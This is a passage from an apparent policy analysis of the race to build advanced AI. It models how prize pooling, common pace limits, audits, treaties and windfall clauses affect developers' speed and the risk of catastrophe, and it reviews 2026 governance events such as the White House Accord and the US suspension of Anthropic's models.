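| Common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Gan does not model an agreement to pool the prize, but its effect can be calculated from the hurdle. Suppose each of the three developers' businesses is worth 1, so that the prize is worth 3 and the whole industry 6. The developers agree that the winner will keep half the prize and all three will split the other half equally. They now compete for 1.5, and each is sure of 1.5 if it survives (its own business plus 0.5 from the pool). The total is still 6, so π falls from 0.5 to 0.25.

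The hurdle becomes 0.75% + 0.075 × 2 × 0.25, or 4.5%. Halving κ gives the same figure, because κ and π enter the hurdle only as a product. Pooling half the prize would lengthen takeoff from 18 months to about 29 and cut the probability of catastrophe from 75% to about 49%. A designer can aim for this by sharing income, as the proposed windfall clause for AI profits would, or by making a head start less valuable, for example by helping customers switch to a later model.

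Pooling half the prize removes 26 percentage points of risk. Pooling the other half takes π to zero, which is equivalent to having no speed-dependent contest, and removes another 37. A modest sharing scheme would therefore reduce risk by less than its size suggests. Even full pooling leaves the risk twice as high as under a common rule, because each developer still ignores the danger to the others.

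The effect also depends on where the money goes. If a government taxed away half the prize and spent it elsewhere, the developers would again compete for 1.5, but each would be sure of only 1. The industry's total would fall to 4.5, π would be a third, and the hurdle would be 5.75% instead of 4.5%. Developers with a larger secure income have more to lose in a catastrophe, and the prize matters less to them. A body that pays part of the pool to countries without developers may have good reasons to do so, but can expect to slow the race less.

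All these figures assume that the winner pays. If the developers think there is only a 50% chance of that, the π that guides their decisions is 0.375, and the hurdle is 6.4%. A pool that everyone expects to collapse once somebody wins would not slow the race at all.

A common rule that may delay arrival by no more than 12 months gives a takeoff of 30 months and a 47% probability of catastrophe, almost the same as pooling half the prize. To enforce the rule, somebody has to monitor how much research each developer does. Pooling needs no such monitoring, but somebody has to collect from a winner that may by then be very powerful.

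### More developers, and one that holds back

Adding developers raises the hurdle. If the prize is still worth three times each business, the hurdle is 5.0% for two developers, 8.3% for three and 10.6% for four. Two developers would put 11% of their compute into capability research, with a 53% probability of catastrophe. Four would put in 95%, all the compute not reserved for safety, and the probability would be 81%. With each new rival, a developer has one more competitor to take the prize from and counts a smaller part of the total danger.

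This result assumes that the industry's total hazard at a given speed stays the same however many developers there are. If each new developer adds its own hazard, individual developers may slow down as the field grows, but total risk still rises in all of Gan's calculations, which go up to five developers. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) similarly finds that when a fixed pool of resources is divided among more firms, the firms shift resources from safety to speed.

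Both results favour merging projects. But Gan counts only the developers' own stakes, so the calculation leaves out what a merged project might do with its power. If a project ended up governing the world, as in MacAskill and Hadshar's scenario, Gan's model would count that as a success provided the project kept control of its AI.

One developer's restraint helps much less than a rule for everyone. If one of the three slowed to the pace of the common rule, the other two would cut their research share only from 50% to 35%. The probability of catastrophe would fall to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction that the same limit would achieve if it bound all three. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors are more hopeful about unilateral restraint. They find that when one company convincingly commits to caution, its competitors should slow down as well, according to UChicago Harris (2026), the policy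 school where two of them work.

In Gan's model, when one developer slows down slightly, the others' response depends on the size of the prize. The race between them becomes closer to a contest of two, in which a head start counts for more, so they have a reason to speed up. But each also expects to earn more and so has more to lose in a catastrophe, which is a reason to slow down. The second effect is stronger if the prize is worth more than *N* × (*N* − 2) times each business, which is three times for three developers. Gan's baseline is exactly at that threshold, so the others would not react. Pooling half the prize reduces the ratio from three to one, and the others would then speed up slightly. A body that pools income should therefore not count on voluntary pledges to slow the race further. Halving κ, the other way of lowering the hurdle, doesn't change the ratio, so it wouldn't have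 this effect.

### Publishing everything, or auditing safety

If every developer publishes its capability findings immediately, they all slow to the pace of the common rule without anyone imposing it. They work at the same frontier, so none can get ahead and the contest disappears. A developer that does more research brings everyone's arrival forward by the same amount and adds to one shared danger. It weighs earlier arrival against added danger in the same proportion as the industry would, and the hurdle falls to *r*.

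Gan presents immediate publication of every finding as an ideal case. If developers delay publication, they keep a head start for that long, which restores part of the contest. They may also keep some research private. Publication could help foreign rivals, and it could also help people who want to misuse AI, a danger the model does not include. Some developers already publish model weights, but that is different from publishing every finding as it is made.

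Auditing safety does much less to slow a race. In September 2026, six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits that does not limit how fast they develop AI. Gan concludes that it will not slow the race, because each company still gains as much from speeding up. It could still lower the risk if the audits led companies to do more safety work. If every developer raised its safety share from 5% to 25%, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 53.6%. The developers would also feel safer and raise their research share from 50% to 75%, which would offset part of the benefit.

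The same safety effort is far more effective without a race. With a 25% safety share and no speed-dependent contest, the probability is 8.2%, and 4.1% under a common rule. Safety standards therefore work better with a smaller prize than alone.

### How much the numbers can bear

Anyone can check the hurdle by hand, but the probabilities are far less reliable because they depend on a simulation built from assumptions. Gan takes the 18-month takeoff and the 75% probability of catastrophe from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and calls both figures illustrative.

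The result depends most on how dangerous full-speed development is. If the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the racing hurdle falls to 1.7%, and a common rule lowers the probability by 21 percentage points instead of 69. If the probability is 10%, each month of delay is worth only 0.63% at the assumed racing speed. That is below the 0.75% hurdle developers would have with no contest, so they would put more than half their compute into research even if the prize did not depend on speed. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher gives a probability of 5% to 10%. Those surveys do not cover a full-speed takeoff, which is probably more dangerous than the average future. Still, developers who believe such figures would have little reason to slow down if the prize shrank.

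Gan also has no independent measurement of κ. Gan assumes that racing developers put half their compute into capability research, then finds the κ that would make them do so. This assumption is why the contest contributes so much to the hurdle. Developers might race for other reasons, such as believing that the danger is small or wanting to be the people who build AGI. If so, the true κ is lower, and pooling the prize would achieve less than the table suggests.

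The share of the risk Gan attributes to the contest also depends on the order of the calculation. Removing the contest first closes 91% of the gap in catastrophe probability between racing and a common rule. If developers first count all the danger from their own research, the risk falls from 75% to 33%, and removing the contest closes only the remaining 39% of the gap. Averaging the two orders gives 65%, or 44% when the full-speed probability is 25%. The order matters because the contest and the uncounted danger multiply each other's effects: a developer that ignores two-thirds of the danger it creates responds three times as strongly to any prize. A liability rule that made developers bear more of that danger could therefore have some of the same effect as a smaller prize.

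The length of takeoff has less effect on the contest's share, but it does change how much developers put into research. If κ stays at 0.075 and a full-speed takeoff would last only 12 months, developers put the maximum of 95% into research. Arrangements strong enough for an 18-month takeoff could therefore be too weak for a faster one.

Foreign rivals are the most serious omission for an international body. Pooling half the prize delays the three developers by about 11 months, while estimates of China's lag behind the United States centre on about seven months. An outsider that kept its pace could therefore overtake them. The outsider might also slow down, because it would have less American progress to borrow, but members could not count on that. Fear of the outsider would give them a reason to race that pooling the prize among themselves could not remove.

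### When rivals can respond

In Gan's model, each developer chooses one research share and keeps it throughout. Real developers and governments can watch each other and react, which may make restraint easier.

People often describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by building whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither did. Whether that is right depends on the prize and the danger. Take two governments that can either pause or build, and count the outcome when both pause as zero. The winner gains *W*, the loser loses *L*, and a catastrophe costs each side *C*. Whoever gets there first causes a catastrophe with probability *m*. If the other side has paused, building is worth (1 − *m*) × *W* − *m* × *C*. Pausing is at least as good when

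*m* ≥ *W* / (*W* + *C*)

If a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is a 10% chance of catastrophe. Above it, the game is a stag hunt, in which each side prefers to pause if it is confident that the other will. Halving the prize lowers the threshold to about 5%, so a pause could hold between governments that are less worried about catastrophe. The pause would still fail if one government put the chance at 2%.

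The calculation changes if the other side is already building. Suppose that joining the race gives a government an even chance of winning. A catastrophe is as likely whether it joins or not, so *C* drops out, and the gain from joining is

½ × (1 − *m*) × (*W* + *L*)

The gain from joining a race already under way is positive unless catastrophe is certain. Greater fear of disaster can persuade governments not to start a race, but does little to persuade one of them to leave. Tan's *The Suicide Region* starts from the puzzle that the United States and China are speeding up their investment while acknowledging that AGI could cause a global catastrophe. An agreement can reduce the gain from joining by narrowing the gap between the winner's and loser's outcomes (*W* + *L*). If the loser ended up as well off as the winner, neither government would gain anything by joining.

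Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors find the same trap among companies. Above a critical number of firms, each keeps racing even though achieving AGI has negative expected value. Dziuda's explanation, as UChicago Harris reports it, is that a catastrophe would also hit firms that stayed out, so they may as well race and hope to win. Making frontier AI unprofitable would not end such a race, because companies would still prefer winning to losing. Limits on compute do not always help either. More resources always bring AGI sooner, but when there are few firms they can also make it safer, because developers have resources left over for safety.

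*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change their speed at any moment. A safety threshold rises steadily at *g*, a fraction of the firms' top speed, and disaster is possible only when the more capable firm is above it. A firm's profit grows with its own capability at a rate α and shrinks with its rival's at a rate β. The firms can race, or pace themselves by advancing only as fast as the threshold. Their choice depends on the effective hazard, λ, a measure of how dangerous it is to race from the threshold onwards.

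If λ is below (1 − *g*) × (α − β), racing is stable and permanent pacing is not, at least when firms respond only to their current positions. If λ is above (1 − *g*) × α, pacing is stable and a permanent race is not. Between the two cutoffs, both are stable, and two firms may race even though both would rather pace, because neither can get the better outcome by slowing down alone.

Fudenberg and Koh's cutoffs suggest that a smaller prize could make a permanent race unstable, though they do not study this case. A firm's gain from its own progress, α, consists of α − β, which it would earn if both firms advanced together, and β, which comes from getting ahead. β is the closest thing in the model to the payoff to control. In one of their examples, α is 2, β is 1 and *g* is ½, so the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. With λ between them at 0.9, the firms might either race or pace. Suppose an agreement reduced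 β to 0.6 and left the gain from joint progress at 1, so that α became 1.6. The upper cutoff would fall to 0.8, below λ, and a permanent race would no longer be stable.

The lower cutoff would stay at 0.5, since it depends only on what the firms gain together. If λ were 0.4, they would race however small β became, because the profits from faster progress would outweigh the danger to them. Sharing the prize can therefore stop companies from racing out of rivalry, but not from taking a risk they consider worthwhile.

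Gan also disagrees with Fudenberg and Koh about voluntary restraint. Gan concludes that a pledge to keep to the common rule's pace would not hold, since each developer would gain by speeding up again. In Fudenberg and Koh's model it can hold without a regulator, because a firm that speeds up can expect its rival to do the same. But if a firm can hide its progress for a time *L*, it can build a lead of *L* × (1 − *g*) before its rival responds. With *g* at ½ and a lag of six months, that is three months of progress at top speed. When the hazard stays between the two cutoffs, pacing survives only if the lag is short enough. Outside evaluators working inside the companies could shorten the lag.

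Openness can make some races more dangerous. Emery and colleagues find that developers compete less when they learn that they are far apart, but take less care over safety when they learn that they are close. The second effect can outweigh the first when small leads are very decisive. When small leads matter less, public information often makes a race safer. Opening developers' research to inspection is therefore less risky if the body has already made a small lead less valuable.

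Experiments suggest that people may not respond to payoffs as all these models assume. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by Domingos and Han in which pairs of people repeatedly chose between slow, safe development and fast, unsafe development. Unsafe choices raised the chance that the winner would lose everything, up to a maximum that varied between groups. An evolutionary model of the game predicted more cautious strategies when this maximum was 90% than when it was 60%, but the planned comparison found no clear difference between the two groups. An exploratory analysis linked unsafe choices to the opponent's previous move, whether the player was ahead or behind, and the player's own first move. The players were not running AI companies, but if developers behave similarly, an agreement made after the first unsafe moves may need to change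 the payoffs by more than the models suggest.

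## What binds a state and what binds a company

A government can tax, license, break up or close a company, so it can reduce what the company gains from sole control even if the company objects. A powerful state has no court above it, so other states can limit it only through an arrangement it prefers to keep or by holding something it needs. The formulas for races and breakaways leave out this difference and treat companies and governments alike.

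### Two kinds of actor

OpenAI's November 2026 essay *People must remain in control of the future*, by chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman, contrasts companies, which compete for customers, with countries, which increasingly regard the most capable AI systems as vital to their security.

A company depends on investors and staff, who can leave it. When the US government restricted Anthropic's best models in June 2026, the company had just filed for a stock market listing, and a recent funding round had valued it at $965 billion. Kahn (2026) wrote in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that further restrictions could make investors doubt that Anthropic would stay at the frontier. Staff also have some influence. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind signed a letter urging Washington to regulate AI and slow it down,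 according to *Donald Trump is trying to rename AI* in The Indian Express.

States answer to fewer people than companies do, and they have a poor record of keeping promises that carry no penalties. In 2015 a group of government experts at the United Nations agreed on 11 norms for state behavior online, which the General Assembly later endorsed. The Indian Express notes that the norms are still voluntary and that attacks on critical infrastructure continue.

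| | Company | State |
|---|---|---|
| What it gains from sole control | Monopoly income, a higher share price, power over customers | Military strength, leverage over other states, control at home |
| What it fears | Losing customers, investors, staff or chips; action by its own government | Attack or coercion by a state with better AI; dependence on foreign models |
| Who can punish it | Courts, regulators, investors, suppliers | Other states, through sanctions, export controls or force; voters, in a democracy |
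| What outsiders can inspect | Whatever its government has the legal power to demand | What it agrees to open, plus what satellites and spies can see |
| How quickly it can change course | Hours to withdraw a model; one board decision to drop a pledge; longer to change its charter | Hours to issue an order; months or years to pass a law or negotiate a treaty |

A state or a company can quickly reverse a decision that only its leadership has to approve. A promise is therefore safer if undoing it requires a vote in parliament, the consent of outside shareholders or the agreement of a foreign partner.

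### Laws that shrink a company's prize

Governments already have several tools for reducing what a company gains by being alone at the frontier, but whether they work depends on their design. An ordinary profits tax, for example, doesn't slow the developers in Gan's baseline race, where each of three developers has a business worth 1 and the winner gets a further prize worth 3. A 21% tax on all profits, the US federal rate, cuts the value of each business to 0.79 and the prize to 2.37. The prize is still half of what the industry stands to earn, so the developers race as hard as before. To slow them, the tax has to fall more heavily on income from being ahead than on other profits.

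Licensing can do more, because a developer gains little from a model it may not sell or use. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes principles for a law on frontier developers. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, regulators could block a model's release, training or internal use if the risk was unacceptable. Covering internal use is important because a licence that covered only sales would miss a model that a company kept for its own research.

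Competition law can make a dominant company share data or sell off a division, but it is slow. The US government sued Google over its search monopoly in October 2020 and won in August 2024. It took until September 2025 for the judge to order Google to share some search data with its rivals. That pace might be fast enough for a market in which the lead changes hands every few months and one company slowly becomes entrenched, but it would be too slow to help if a lead became decisive within a year.

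Governments can also change who owns a company, for example by taking shares or blocking a foreign buyer. All these tools depend on the government remaining stronger than the company and not wanting control of frontier AI for itself.

### Charters and trusts

Companies have also tried to bind themselves through their ownership. In 2019 OpenAI, until then a nonprofit, set up a for-profit arm and capped what investors could earn from it. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they had put in, so a $10 million investment could return no more than $1 billion. Anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit, which controlled the company.

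OpenAI's cap on investor returns gave investors less reason to push for sole control of AGI. It did much less to reduce the payoff for OpenAI as a whole, because the nonprofit would have collected the returns above the cap, and it did not reduce the power that would come with being the only holder of AGI. The nonprofit's legal purpose was the protection against misuse of that power. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* argues that OpenAI's articles of incorporation make any goal of building AGI secondary to the duty to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity.

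Investors pressed for a more ordinary structure, and SoftBank made part of a large investment conditional on the change. OpenAI had planned to end the nonprofit's control, but in May 2025, after discussions with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, it announced that the nonprofit would stay in charge. That October the for-profit arm became OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation without the cap. The nonprofit received about 26% of the shares and kept the right to appoint the board.

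So control survived, at least formally, but the limit on returns did not. The most likely reason is that two public officials had legal authority over charities and could have gone to court. A limit written into a charter is much stronger if somebody outside the company can enforce it. The directors of a public benefit corporation have to weigh its public purpose against shareholders' interests, but under Delaware law only shareholders, not customers or foreign governments, can sue them for failing to do so. In August 2026 Altman warned that a handful of companies or people might end up controlling AI (SiliconANGLE, *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered*, 2026). Neither OpenAI's old cap nor its new structure would prevent that.

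Anthropic, also a public benefit corporation, has a Long-Term Benefit Trust whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. They hold a special class of shares that lets them elect a majority of its directors, which makes it harder for investors to replace a cautious board. But a large enough supermajority of shareholders can change the trust's terms without the trustees' consent. The trust would matter most when the trustees were about to cost shareholders a great deal of money, and shareholders would then have the most reason to use that power.

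A trust like this changes who decides what to do with a lead. The lead still brings the same income and power, so the trustees themselves could conclude that their company ought to win.

### Pledges that depend on rivals

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, included a promise to pause the training of more powerful models if the company's safety measures fell behind. Anthropic removed that promise when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. Semafor reported at the time that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Leads at the frontier usually last weeks, so the company would rarely have a significant one, and it would pause mainly when it had little to lose by doing so.

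Nobody outside Anthropic could stop the change, because the company had made the promise on its own and no other party had given anything in return or had a right to enforce it. Anthropic's reason for the change fits what the race models predict about a developer that holds back alone.

Later in 2026 both leading American developers nevertheless slowed down for a time. OpenAI paused the training and testing of its most capable models in September for safety and security work, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). Anthropic delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Diario TI reports that the company also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and planned to move more than 100 others. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay and presented these measures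 as experiments rather than permanent commitments.

These decisions involved real sacrifices, so not every voluntary step is just publicity, but it is unclear how far anyone can rely on the next one. Amodei maintains that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that the company sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing and sometimes does not.

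Amodei also describes how good practices can spread without a contract. He asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them. After a few recruits have done so, he says, other companies become much more interested in the practice. Because this works through competition for staff, it suits practices that staff can see and that do not make a company fall behind its competitors. It is poorly suited to spreading a long pause, which would put a company behind.

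In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei called for the industry to improve its models more slowly. He also committed Anthropic to giving independent evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's. Altman agreed that the industry needed to slow down and supported giving independent evaluators access, according to Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'*.

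Evaluators inside a company can reduce how long it could hide its progress, but only if someone is free to tell the other companies or a regulator what they found, and if the company cannot end their access when the findings become inconvenient. The September pledge alone guarantees neither. In November Amodei asked for a law, modeled on bank supervision, that would make every frontier company admit such evaluators. He thinks self-regulation is not enough because a single company that failed to comply could endanger the public.

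### The White House Accord

President Trump and leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. ABP Live's *Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence’ AI Accord* describes it as a one-page agreement. Each company promises four things:

- controls that monitor what its models can do during training and use, especially in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and that keep them from hacking other systems
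- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and makes sure that the company fixes any problems
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses the same controls
- an independent committee of its board that receives the reports and oversees the repairs

The companies will also meet to agree on standards. Kumari points out in *US AI accord* that the Accord doesn't create a common government-appointed auditor or prescribe a single way of testing. Each company can therefore choose its own auditor, and the results of different audits may not be comparable.

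*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the agreement as voluntary. It sets no penalty for a company that breaks it, and Trump praised its "tremendous self-policing". According to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, it may later make sense to turn the steps into law. In October a new government task force said developers must report security incidents with their models, according to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (2026).

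The Accord could make individual models safer, but its audits test whether a company's controls work. A company with excellent controls could still gain everything that sole control of frontier AI offers, and Gan's model gives little reason to expect such audits to slow a race. The Accord also binds only the companies, although the president signed it. It contains no promise to foreign governments about how the United States will use American models.

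### A common limit on capability

OpenAI's November essay goes further than the Accord by proposing an industry-wide limit on how far AI may surpass people. The limit would rise as safeguards improve and as people become more capable. Before crossing each threshold, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were sufficient. The first threshold would depend on whether people can still reliably monitor what a model does.

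The essay proposes to measure capability partly by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. The model reads a text of *n* pieces, usually words or parts of words, and gives each actual next piece a probability *p*ᵢ. Perplexity is

exp(−(1/*n*) × Σ ln *p*ᵢ)

If the model gives every correct piece a probability of 1/8, its perplexity is 8, the same as if it were guessing among eight equally likely options. A better model has a lower perplexity.

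Perplexity is harder to compare between two companies' models because they may split text differently. Suppose one model treats a word as a single piece and gives it a probability of 1/8, while another splits the word into three pieces and gives each a probability of 1/2. Both give the whole word a probability of 1/8, but the first has a perplexity of 8 and the second has a perplexity of 2. A common limit on perplexity would require the same text and the same way of counting.

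Even then, a developer could make a model more useful without changing its perplexity score. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, who had set out the idea eight days earlier, acknowledged that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI therefore wants to combine it with other evaluations. The company has committed to publishing its own figures despite their commercial sensitivity, but they come from internal code that outsiders cannot check.

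OpenAI argues for a common limit on the grounds that a company that slows down alone cannot know whether the others are slowing down too, which is the stag hunt problem again. A shared limit could give each company confidence in the others, but only if somebody checks that they all comply. Diario TI notes that OpenAI's essay does not specify where the first limit should be, who would verify it or what would happen to a company that exceeded it.

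The essay also gives governments no specific role. This is a little surprising, since two months earlier OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* had called for national and international standards with the United States in the lead. It is also a practical weakness, because competition law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to hold back their products, so a private pact to limit capability might be illegal unless a government approved it. Amodei would let a qualified public agency set the thresholds and block models that crossed them without matching improvements in safety, though he doesn't propose specific thresholds either.

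### How a government redirects a company

Anthropic's dealings with the US government in 2026 show that a company's own rules may count for little when its government objects to them. The Pentagon wanted the right to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic sought exceptions for autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. In February Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the models. In March the Pentagon declared the company a "supply chain risk" and barred defence contractors from using its models in government work. Anthropic challenged that designation in court.

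The government went further on 12 June, when it ordered Anthropic under export control rules to cut off every foreign national from its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the only way to comply was to disable both models for everyone, and the company did so the same evening. Its older models stayed available.

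The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards, which were meant to block the hacking abilities of the underlying Mythos model. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* traces the discovery to researchers at Amazon. Anthropic called the weakness narrow and said that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same things. It accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a fair and transparent process set out in law.

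Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the order as an escalation in the use of export controls. Some observers saw it as another punishment for Anthropic, Kahn reports, while Dean Ball, a former adviser to the administration, said he could not tell whether it was that or extreme caution about national security. A company may not be able to tell either, but it has to obey the order whatever the motive.

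The government then let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a select group of approved organisations, and on 30 June, 18 days after the order, it lifted the controls on Fable 5. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) also reports that OpenAI had meanwhile limited GPT-5.6 to a small set of approved customers after a government request. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said his department had worked with Anthropic to ensure "alignment" with US interests, according to Fortune (2026). An executive order from the same month provides for the government to get certain models up to 30 days before other trusted partners, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). An earlier draft had allowed up to 90 days.

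The episode shows that officials could withdraw a frontier model worldwide within hours and choose who used it next. The government did not seize the weights or run the company, and the episode cannot show how a government would behave if it believed that a model conferred decisive power.

Britain's AI Security Institute began testing leading models before release soon after it was created in 2023, under voluntary arrangements with developers. Similar arrangements in the United States rest on 2024 memoranda that are not legally binding (Jackson 2024, *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*). In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give the British institute new models until US authorities had reviewed them. A British official confirmed the request, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models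 from UK agency*.

A US official explained that "they're American companies" and said the policy applied to every new frontier model, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. In practice, the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, but Anthropic had not shared Mythos 5.1, which came out on 1 September. The institute's director wrote that no organisation outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1, ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reported. Anthropic may have decided this before anyone asked, so the request may not fully explain the decision.

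By 12 October the White House had reversed its position, and the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute would again test models before release. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* reports that he credited conversations between ministers and technology executives. Asked whether the arrangement would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". The US government had used a legal order in June, but here a request appears to have been enough, and the British government had no contract or treaty under which it could object.

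### What a contract or a treaty has to reach

A contract among companies can settle how they share income, research findings or access, but it does not bind their governments. Courts generally excuse a company from a promise that the law forbids it to keep, so an American developer could cut off a foreign partner on government orders and owe that partner little or nothing.

An agreement can meet the compliance condition for companies but not for their government. Suppose four equal companies sign an agreement that gives each a quarter of the total value. Each has a 30% chance of seizing all of it, and an attempt would cost 10% of the total. A company needs a share of at least 20% to stay in (0.3 − 0.1), so 25% is enough for all four. Their government, which did not sign, has a 90% chance of taking control of the capability at the same cost. It would need 80% but receives only what it collects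 in tax, perhaps 21%. The numbers are illustrative, but the result holds whenever a government can seize far more than the agreement gives it.

A treaty binds states, so each state has to control the companies that train models on its territory. Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, proposes in Persuasion that states agree to prohibit superintelligence. Each member would prevent anyone from developing it on its territory, and members would respond to attempts elsewhere with export controls, sanctions or cooperation between intelligence services. The proposal depends on whether every member can find and stop a training run at home.

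Older treaties have dealt with this by requiring states to regulate private conduct. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 makes states responsible for what their private companies do in space and requires them to authorise and continually supervise those activities. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires each member to pass criminal laws against the conduct it bans and to apply them to its citizens abroad. An AI treaty would need something similar, or a developer could move a training run to a data centre in a country that had not joined.

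The events of June show that the United States already has part of this power. Export controls can keep foreigners away from a model, but the order did not forbid American citizens to use Fable 5 at home or to build its successor. The government also acted on a weakness that Amazon's researchers had found, and a discovery like that would do little to assure treaty partners that no secret project exists. Under the White House Accord, the audit reports go to the companies' own boards. To promise that no American developer would exceed a limit, the United States would need the right to see and stop training runs, probably through a law like the one Amodei proposes. Its partners would have to ask the same of China and its developers.

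A government that licenses every training run, places inspectors in every company and sees each model first can keep its promises to other states, but it is also much better placed to take the most capable system for itself. Domestic control without any limit on the government would move the payoff from companies to the state, where fewer people can punish misuse. Governments should therefore acquire these powers under an agreement that also lets other members see how each government uses them, for example by requiring inspection reports to go to foreign partners and the home government at the same time.

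## Sharing income and ownership

A company or country that will be paid if a rival wins has less reason to try to win by any means. Suppose two equally matched companies compete for an income of 100. If the winner keeps everything, the difference between winning and losing is 100. If each company holds a claim on 30% of whatever the other earns, the winner keeps 70, the loser receives 30, and the difference is 40. Both still expect 50 on average. In the compliance condition, the claim raises *s*, the share a party gets by staying in. If the others can enforce the claim against a party that breaks away, it also lowers *v*, the yield from sole control.

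### The windfall clause

A windfall clause is a contract in which an AI company promises to give away part of its profits if they become enormous. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) proposes brackets like those of an income tax. The thresholds are percentages of gross world product, the world economy's total output, so they rise as the economy grows. In the paper's example, a company owes nothing on profits up to 0.1% of gross world product, 1% of those between 0.1% and 1%, 20% of those between 1% and 10%, and 50% of those above 10%.

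If a company made a profit of $5 trillion in 2060, and world output that year were $268 trillion (both in 2010 dollars), it would owe nothing on the first $268 billion, 1% on the next $2.412 trillion ($24.12 billion), and 20% on the remaining $2.32 trillion ($464 billion). The total would be $488.12 billion, just under 10% of its profits.

| Profit as a share of world output | Part of the profit the company gives away |
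|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0% |
| 1% | 0.9% |
| 2% | 10.5% |
| 10% | 18.1% |
| 50% | 43.6% |

Very few companies would ever have to pay. Apple's profits in 2018 were about 0.06% of world output, Saudi Aramco was the only company above 0.1%, and O'Keefe and colleagues found no company in history whose profits exceeded 1%. A developer could therefore dominate the AI market for years without owing anything.

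The brackets would also do little to slow a race. In Gan's baseline, the winner's business and prize are worth 4 together. If the winner gave 10% of that to outsiders, the racing hurdle (how much a month's delay must reduce risk before developers accept it) would fall only from 8.3% to 7.7%. O'Keefe and colleagues wanted to spread wealth, and they offer the brackets as a proof of concept. A body that wanted to slow a race would need higher rates that start at much lower profits.

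Companies might sign because the promise costs little while success is remote. Suppose a company in 2019 had a 1% chance of reaching the profits in the example by 2060, and would then owe $488.12 billion every year. With future payments discounted at 10% a year, the promise costs, in billions of dollars,

0.01 × Σ 488.12 × 0.9^*t* ≈ 0.65

where the sum runs over every year from *t* = 41. That is about 60% more than the largest corporate donor gave in 2015. In return the company might gain goodwill, find it easier to recruit, and face less risk that a government will expropriate it.

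The promise becomes more expensive as success comes closer. If the company had an even chance of reaching those profits in five years, the same promise would cost about $1.4 trillion. This is why O'Keefe and colleagues call their project time-sensitive, and some of that time has already passed. Anthropic would have to earn about $97 billion a year indefinitely, a little under 0.1% of today's world output, to justify its $965 billion valuation at the same 10% rate.

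Investors are another obstacle, because a company that has not signed can offer them higher returns. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that signatories could pay in non-voting shares and keep the right to sell new shares that have first claim on profits. That would protect new investors at the recipients' expense. They also cite OpenAI's cap on investor returns as a precedent, though the company has since dropped it.

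### Why a leader might sign

In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) argue that companies can gain from a windfall clause even if it brings them no goodwill. They add the clause to Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's race model, in which taking care slows a company down. The clause takes effect only if every competitor signs, so no company is bound by it while competing against one that has not signed.

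Let Δ be the leader's advantage in capability over its nearest rival. Let *e* be the fraction of the prize's value that a company loses if a rival wins instead. When companies know each other's capabilities, the leader chooses a safety level of

*s* = Δ / *e*

up to a maximum of 1, where *s* is the chance of avoiding a disaster that would leave everyone with nothing. Now suppose the winner has to give away a fraction τ of the prize. Let *a* be how much less a company values a donated dollar than one it keeps, so *a* is 0.2 if a donated dollar is worth 80 cents to it. The clause replaces *e* with a smaller number:

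*e* × (1 − τ) / (1 − τ × *a*)

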